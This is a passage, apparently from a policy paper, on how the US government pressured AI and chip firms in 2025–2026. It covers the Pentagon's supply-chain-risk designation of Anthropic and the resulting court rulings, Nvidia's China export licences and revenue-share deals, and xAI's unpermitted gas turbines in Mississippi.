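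Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off or suspended Claude, and the personnel office blocked it "effective immediately". The Pentagon gave its units 180 days. The difference fits Keohane and Nye's distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. An office that uses a chatbot for drafting can switch quickly, while a command that has built one into classified systems cannot. Trump had just called Anthropic a danger to American troops, but he ordered it to keep supplying them during the phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

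The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. The military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict, and Claude was reportedly among them.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment (Huamani, *Judge*, Associated Press, 2026). This gave the department another supplier, but not an immediate replacement. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a model to classified systems took far more than putting software on a public cloud. He promised that the department would never rely on a single vendor again (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, Washington Technology).

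Anthropic could not exploit this reliance by switching Claude off. Lin's order explains that a model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. In June, by contrast, Anthropic was hosting Fable 5 itself and could withdraw it from everyone. The two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could still withhold the next version of Claude from the military. The next version matters a great deal in a field that moves this fast, a point the appeals court later made against the company.

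Officials meanwhile kept trying to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Lin observed that none of this was consistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software.

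She concluded that the punishment was meant to make a public example of Anthropic, and that officials would probably have been content to make a quiet deal afterwards. The emails support her view, but they also fit an ordinary negotiation in which one side imposes a penalty and then offers to lift it. Either way, the Pentagon still wanted Claude, and punishing Anthropic did not get it the terms it had demanded.

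A quarrel between Trump and Elon Musk in June 2025 went differently because neither side had a ready substitute for the other. Trump suggested that cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be an easy way to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that July that Trump's officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Each man's threat would have badly hurt his own side. The Pentagon, by contrast, could punish Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to take the work and the phase-out let the military keep using Claude in the meantime.

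### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each basis in a different court. On 9 March it sued over the first in the federal district court in northern California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the second.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 for Pentagon purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
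| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the penalties | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on nearly all claims | 25 September: Anthropic loses, 2–1 |

Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation before Trump's and Hegseth's announcements by stopping the government-wide ban and the boycott by defence contractors. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel supply-chain-risk designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain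 risk' designation*.

On 27 August Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it he warned that Anthropic could use backdoors to disable Claude in battle. The government stopped defending that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its lack of trust in the company as its only justification.

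A week later, on 3 September, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right about the law, because Lin had no authority over the second designation, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) presented his statement as a rejection of Lin's ruling.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the outcome depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law. The law covers a person who might "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, with no bad motive needed. On this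 reading, a supplier that openly restricts how its product works can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that neighbouring words such as "sabotage" limited the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which excluded "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority also accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

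The two rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that they excluded it for refusing a contract term. Lin's account better explains the breadth of the February announcements, because a department worried only about its own systems had no need to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit's account better explains the timing, because Anthropic had spoken out about AI safety for years without being punished.

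On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

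At the start of December 2026, one designation against Anthropic had been struck down and the other was in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce the ban covering all federal agencies or Hegseth's boycott. Either side's win could still be reversed on appeal.

### How courts change the balance

AI firms depend on the state for courts, among other things, but a regulator cannot withhold them. Anthropic relied heavily on the courts in 2026, and they protected it against the government.

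The earlier model can include this protection. Suppose a firm would lose 10 if the state carried out its threat (F), would lose 5 by obeying (c), and thinks the probability that the state will act (q) is 0.9. It expects to lose 9 by refusing, so it obeys. If it also expects a court to undo 60% of the harm, F falls to 4 and the expected loss from refusing falls to 3.6, so the firm refuses. The state is as strong and determined as before, but it has less leverage than its force suggests because the law limits the damage it may do.

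Anthropic expected the full penalties to remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcements, early enough to prevent much of that loss. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government cited the company's growth in the months after the injunction as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her order was holding back the penalties during that time.

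The protection was incomplete, especially where officials invoked national security. At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Courts were also slow, taking almost six months to reach a full ruling even in the half of the case that Anthropic won. A smaller company might not have had the money to wait. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus still warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation.

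Judges can also help a government use its leverage by holding it to the law. A threat influences a firm only if the firm expects that complying will spare it, and a government that keeps to the law can promise this more convincingly. The Pentagon's lawyers weakened its threat by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. A firm that believed the lawyers' argument would have had no reason to give in. However, the lawyers were defending a decision already made, and the appeals court did treat Anthropic's refusal as the cause of that decision.

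### Whether a state will tolerate a firm that refuses

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the dispute. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March that such a clash was inevitable. Amodei himself compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If it is that important, Thompson reasoned, a company that controls it and insists on deciding how others use it has a power base independent of the state, which no state will tolerate. Thompson expected that either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position or the government would try to destroy it.

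Neither had happened by December. Anthropic had kept both of its exceptions, government agencies had sought out Mythos, and the company's leaked prospectus still described a path to a much higher valuation. This is evidence against the idea that a state will quickly crush a firm that defies it. It is weaker evidence against Thompson's long-run claim, which concerns AI powerful enough to rival the state. The government may have tolerated Anthropic's refusal because Claude was not that powerful and OpenAI's models could do much of the same work.

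The economist and blogger Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion from the state's monopoly on force. He argued that a government that lets a private company control the most powerful weapon is no longer fully a government, so if AI becomes such a weapon, the state will take control of it. Smith's argument is persuasive about who would win an open fight, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was far from one. The company claimed only a right to refuse to sell a product for two purposes, not a right to use force. The monopoly also belongs to the state as a whole, including judges like Lin. When she blocked the boycott, the government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay or try to enforce the boycott by force.

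Smith could reply that a refusal to sell amounts to a veto when there is no adequate substitute. The appeals court's majority came close to that view, since it allowed the Pentagon to treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk. But the remedy it approved was to stop buying from the supplier, and it gave the Pentagon no power to take over the company.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. He accepted that the Pentagon could cancel the contract, but objected to the attempt to ruin the company for refusing new terms. His objection was that this makes private property depend on the favour of whoever holds office. Chinese technology companies already hold their property under similar conditions. Ball thought that American firms and investors would conclude that no agreement with the government is safe.

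Contractors reacted much as he feared. One source in the contracting industry told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW in April that companies were afraid of being disqualified for past decisions or public stances rather than for poor work, Washington Technology reported. Trade associations told Lin that their members were reworking products to remove Claude. The reaction of investors is less clear. They continued to value Anthropic very highly, but Lin had already blocked the broadest penalties, so they may have been confident in the courts rather than in the government's restraint.

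Fear of this kind probably increases the state's leverage in the short run. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. But a supplier that expects arbitrary treatment can protect itself by avoiding military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer companies to choose from. Ball's objection is therefore practical as well as moral, because the government can use contracts to pressure only firms that are willing to sign them.

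The political scientist Henry Farrell looked at the problem from the state's side, arguing that when a government contracts out work it once did itself, it loses the skills to do that work and comes to depend on the contractor. That dependence gives officials a reason to want control over the contractor, so winning public work can make a company a target. This account explains why the Pentagon could praise Claude's abilities and threaten Anthropic at the same meeting. The defence secretary would have had little reason to give Anthropic an ultimatum if the company had not become important to classified operations.

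Farrell's argument also helps explain Michael's promise never again to rely on one model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon would lose less by punishing any one of them, so its next threat should be easier to believe. But this does not restore the department's ability to build such models itself, and the advantage disappears if the suppliers refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google did support Anthropic, filing a brief in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but OpenAI itself had already taken the Pentagon's contract.

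## Licences for selling Nvidia chips to China

Export licences give Washington influence even over firms that sell it nothing, unlike the contracts that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. It has used them most heavily on Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips that run frontier models. Since April 2025, officials have blocked Nvidia's sales to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the proceeds, and then made a similar deal for a better chip. However, these licences bind chip exporters, and American AI developers buy most of their chips at home.

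### How a chip licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick also used against Anthropic, covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so Nvidia would not avoid them by shipping its chips straight from the factories in Taiwan to China.

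The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. For some chips and destinations, BIS applies a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal. For others, it decides case by case. The buyer's nationality can matter as much as its location. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* clarified that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even if it takes delivery elsewhere.

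The licence requirement makes a threat of refusal easy to believe, because a chip sale is illegal until officials approve it and they can block it by doing nothing. Cutting off a data centre's electricity, by contrast, requires a government to act. Refusing a licence still has drawbacks, since an American company loses sales and its Chinese customers have more reason to buy Chinese chips.

### The H20 and the 15% deal

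The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia had too few buyers for the chips it had made and the supplies it had committed to purchase, and took a charge of $4.5 billion, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). That was about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

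Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump in July. The Commerce Department began issuing licences that month. In August Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they could now sell in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

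The deal produced almost no money. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. By late October, Nvidia's total H20 revenue under the new licences was about $50 million, and the government's 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million.

The Chinese government was part of the reason. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip, just as Nvidia had regained permission to sell it.

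### The H200 and the 25% share

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping and more lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. In a post that ArcaMax quoted, he said 25% would "be paid to the United States of America".

Huang described the bargaining to members of the House in December 2026. Trump first asked for 50% of the revenue, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted Trump's decision on 25%. He told them that Nvidia would have struggled to make a profit at 50%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). But Nvidia's average costs suggest that it could still have made one. In the quarter to April 2026, it spent about 25% of its revenue on producing what it sold and 9% on operating expenses, so a 50% payment would have left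 about 16%. Profits on the older H200 may have been lower than average, but Trump could probably have got more than 25%.

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and comparable chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

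- sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users
- total shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it chooses, before export.

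Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler, who runs BIS at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

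Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made these numbers public in November when he released licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military.

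Few of the chips reached China at first, because Beijing blocked imports. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The following month China let ByteDance and Tencent take some deliveries under its own import licences. The US was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Nvidia wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 stock.

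Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, also put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 chips, so either customers had not yet paid for most of the stock or the estimate was too high.

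### Who gained

The government's 25% of $2.4 billion would be $600 million, a tiny share of the federal budget. The government also got priority for American buyers and some say over which Chinese companies received chips. Nvidia won two reversals of policy, but its licensed sales to China in that last quarter equalled only about 2.5% of its total revenue for the quarter before, which was $96.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year.

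The case is evidence that a state can control a firm's sales. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, yet it redesigned its products, wrote off stock and agreed to hand over revenue because officials could refuse it a licence. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips. The state's influence seems to reach beyond sales. *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November, less than two weeks after he had resigned over allegations about his private life, and cited input from the government that he posed no national security risk.

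The case is much less encouraging as a test of whether a state can hold to a rule. Officials had restricted these chips because they feared that China would use them for advanced AI and military purposes. Nvidia's payment did nothing to reduce that danger, although the testing and screening conditions may have. A firm that has twice negotiated its way out of a ban will reasonably expect to negotiate over the next one. The government's share of the revenue also gives it a financial reason to approve sales. If Nvidia ever sold $100 billion of chips a year to China, stopping the trade would cost a government with a 25% share $25 billion a year.

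China's import policy weakened Washington's position too, because an American licence is worth little to Nvidia if Beijing keeps the chips out, and so the threat to withhold one is weaker. In the earlier model, F had shrunk. In early 2025, losing the Chinese market cost Nvidia a tenth of a quarter's revenue. By mid-2026, China accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, and the company excluded Chinese data-centre sales from its forecasts.

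On 19 November 2026 new US restrictions took effect on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally writes such rules, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Two weeks later the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggling and sales to China. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, partly blamed the government for letting Nvidia make the sales.

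### Whether the government may take a share

The 15% deal of August 2025 appeared to conflict with the Constitution, which forbids Congress to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and with the 2018 export-control act, which bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but it had made their agreement a condition of the licences they needed to sell the chips to China. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

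Huang has described the 25% as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, but that description may not protect the charge in court. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the port. A quarter of the price of an H200 likewise has little to do with the cost of testing it.

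For the H200, the administration therefore collects the money as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for the laboratory test that the licence requires, incur a 25% duty on arrival, and then go on to China. Trump imposed the duty under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. A tariff is legally safer because the constitutional ban covers only taxes on exports. But the order exempts chips for American data centres, so a court might conclude that the duty is in effect an export tax. Nvidia and AMD are in the best position to sue, but both have preferred to pay. The legal limits on the state are weak here because the only firms likely to invoke them value the licence more than the money.

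### Developers at home and abroad

All this pressure fell on a chipmaker, not on AI developers. An American developer that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas exports nothing and needs no licence. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ignored every AI safety rule in force, BIS would have no power to stop Nvidia from delivering chips to their American sites. The January rule helps these companies, because it requires Nvidia to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic in June 2026 only by treating access to its models as an export.

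Chip export licences affect a developer when it builds or rents data centres in certain foreign countries. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the software company Oracle would operate it. The project needed many thousands of Nvidia chips, and sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates requires an American licence.

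Washington used this need to bargain with the Emirates. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Commerce had approved the first chip exports under the two countries' AI agreement after the Emirates made plans to invest in the United States in return. G42 was not yet among the buyers, according to the report. The next month Commerce allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Commerce had set up a similar exchange in 2024, allowing foreign data centres to be approved in advance if the host country promised to keep the technology safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

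None of these conditions governed how OpenAI trains or tests its models. A government could try to add conditions that did, but OpenAI could refuse and build in the United States instead. It would lose a site, some foreign investment and perhaps customers in the region, but its American data centres would keep running. The Emirates had more to lose, because they had no comparable source of chips.

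The November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for the Gulf states and adds one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although qualifying American companies are exempt in those five countries. Exporters anywhere also need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American firm that wants to expand in Malaysia can therefore avoid the licence requirement by not serving large Chinese customers. That would be a change in the firm's behaviour, but it concerns China rather than the safety of its models.

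### Chip supply as a lever at home

Chips could still give a government strong leverage over developers, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the great majority of the most advanced processors. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, but they depend on TSMC too. The machines that print the finest circuits all come from ASML in the Netherlands, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A developer can bring in its own gas turbines if a utility refuses to connect it, but building a substitute for TSMC would take at least several years, if it could be done at all.

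Withholding chips would also be a more usable threat than switching off a data centre. A developer that could not buy more chips would still have its existing ones, so hospitals and ministries could keep using its models. The firm would suffer as its rivals trained better models on newer hardware. The government's immediate loss (S) would therefore be small, while the firm's (F) would grow each month, and officials could restore deliveries as soon as the firm complied. But the threat would have little effect on a firm whose existing chips were enough for what the government wanted to stop, and better algorithms may make that more common. Falling behind China would also seriously harm the country if the restriction lasted.

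The United States would need a new law to do this. The export-control act does not cover sales between American companies at home, because the "in-country" transfers it covers are those within a foreign country. Officials might use the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to invoke against Anthropic, to move one firm to the back of the queue. But Congress allowed that act to be used to control the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, and only when the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. A court would probably be suspicious if the real purpose was to punish a company for breaking a safety rule.

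A workable statute would require a licence to buy or operate more than a set amount of compute, and would forbid chipmakers to supply anyone without one. The Atomic Energy Act already requires American companies to have a licence to possess nuclear material, even if it never leaves the country. The new law would have to cover rented compute, or a developer that lost its licence could rent chips from a cloud company. It would also have to specify which violations justify a refusal and how a firm can get its licence back. Otherwise officials could trade licences for money or favours, as they did with Nvidia, and developers would have little reason to think that their licences depended on obeying the safety rules.

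## Electricity and permits: xAI's turbines in Memphis and the votes on data centres

Rationing chips at home would take a new law, but local and state authorities can already block a data centre. A town or county has to approve the use of the land, and a utility has to agree to connect the site to the grid, usually on terms that a state commission oversees. State or county regulators issue air permits for generators, including the diesel backups at most sites, and water permits for cooling and waste water.

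The grid connection is often the slowest of these. The largest AI sites planned in the United States each need at least a gigawatt, enough for roughly 800,000 homes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large new ones could wait up to seven years for power. By the end of 2025, developers had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand, over twice the grid's record peak. Many of those projects will never go ahead, but the serious ones still have to wait in the same queue.

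### From Memphis to Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, avoided the wait by generating its own power. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company for the region, did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November. By then xAI had installed gas turbines to make up the shortfall.

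xAI had no air permits for its Memphis turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers have fought the turbines since 2024, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In August 2024 SELC asked the county health department for any permits and learned there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The mayor said only 15 were operating, but thermal images then showed more than 30 running.

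In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that SELC represents, gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a private lawsuit. xAI then removed the turbines it had no permit for, and on 2 July the county approved the other 15. The notice ended about a year of running turbines without permits, which county officials had not tried to stop. Complying was fairly easy for xAI, because its permit was almost ready and it had found another place for turbines.

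On 16 July, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The site is about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre. Because the turbines that power the Tennessee data centre are in Mississippi, the county regulators in Memphis have no authority over its power supply.

On 25 July xAI emailed its plans to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, which replied four days later. The department's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) accepted that the turbines were "mobile", because they would stay on trailers, and "temporary", because each would be on site for less than twelve months. On that basis they needed no air permit.

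The number of turbines then grew quickly. An inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a later settlement with the company, lists the arrival date and expected output of each one. Adding them up gives these totals:

| Date | Turbines | Combined output | Latest official or legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW | State exempts them from permits (July) |
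| 31 January 2026 | 27 | 505 MW | Federal environment agency states that such turbines need permits (January) |
| 14 April 2026 | 37 | 805 MW | State permits a separate, permanent plant (March); NAACP sues |
| 31 May 2026 | 58 | 1,387 MW | NAACP asks the court to stop the turbines (May) |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW | Federal government asks the court to dismiss the suit (June) |

Of the 69 turbines, 32 arrived after the NAACP sued. In May the regulator said that xAI did not have to tell it about new turbines, according to Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

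The permit that Mississippi granted in March covers 41 permanent turbines with stricter pollution controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) suggests how much pollution the missing permits might have spared the neighbours. The permanent plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, a year, while the first 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,733 tons with less than half the generating capacity. These figures are maximums, and xAI maintains that air monitoring has shown no breach of federal standards.

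### The settlement and the lawsuit

By July 2026 the oldest turbines were reaching their twelve-month limit, while supply problems were delaying the permanent plant. Under the order of 30 July, xAI agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines, test emissions from some of the existing ones, and retire all 69 on fixed dates, the last in July 2027. In return, the regulator let 13 stay past the twelve-month limit, until the end of December 2026. It also agreed that running the turbines without permits had broken no state rule, and imposed no fine.

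The federal case has gone worse for xAI. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the lawsuit but refused to let it end the case (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later the department filed a new claim, arguing that no such suit can continue over the government's objection. On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the state's contrary opinion did not bind her (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or owes anything.

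The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 until Brown's ruling would cost at most about $57 million, less than 0.3% of the $20 billion that xAI is investing in Mississippi. If Brown counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation lasting a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. xAI has told an appeals court that a shutdown would cost it "billions of dollars". In the earlier model's terms, the cost of obeying (c) may have been higher than even a large fine (F), so xAI could have expected to save money by running the turbines and paying later.

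### Why nobody shut the turbines down

Mississippi's officials may simply have believed that xAI was within the law. Their reading of the rules had some basis, since the state exempts mobile generators that run for less than a year. But according to SELC, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected that reading in January 2026, when it stated that even portable and temporary turbines need permits. Mississippi kept to its view. The regulator had a reason to favour those 13 turbines, which can meet the emission limits set for the permanent plant, but it then relaxed its own twelve-month condition because xAI could not meet it.

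Governor Tate Reeves was more open about what the state had to lose. He wrote to the court that xAI's investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, and that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy". Reeves had called the investment the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

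The federal government's reason was military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the court that Grok gave "critical support" to American forces and that they had used it in attacks on Iran. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the Justice Department later accused the NAACP of threatening national security by trying to cut off the power supply, and pointed out that the state regulator had "declined any enforcement".

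This comes close to the worry that governments will not enforce their rules on AI firms they rely on. The federal government opposed enforcing an ordinary pollution law against xAI, and gave its own use of the firm's model, Grok, as the reason. It may not have relied on Grok as heavily as its lawyers suggested. Stanley also told the court that Grok was one of four AI models supporting critical work on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*. The military therefore had alternatives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had been willing to exclude Anthropic, even though it was using the firm's model in a war.

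Stanley's warning was also milder than xAI's. He said that hindering xAI from improving Grok would make it harder for the military to keep pace with adversaries. The company's lawyers argued that without the turbines Grok "would effectively cease to function", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). They added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If that is right, a regulator that cut off xAI's power would also hurt two of its competitors and their customers.

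The NAACP could act where the authorities would not because it bears hardly any of the losses from enforcement. For the two governments, those losses (S) had grown to include an investment boom and a military tool. For the people living beside the turbines, they are close to nothing, and the gain (R) is cleaner air and undisturbed sleep. Congress let private groups sue polluters so that enforcement would not depend entirely on officials. But the governments' losses can still affect the case, because Brown must consider the public interest before she can order a preliminary shutdown, and both governments have told her that it lies in keeping the turbines on.

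### The votes of November 2026

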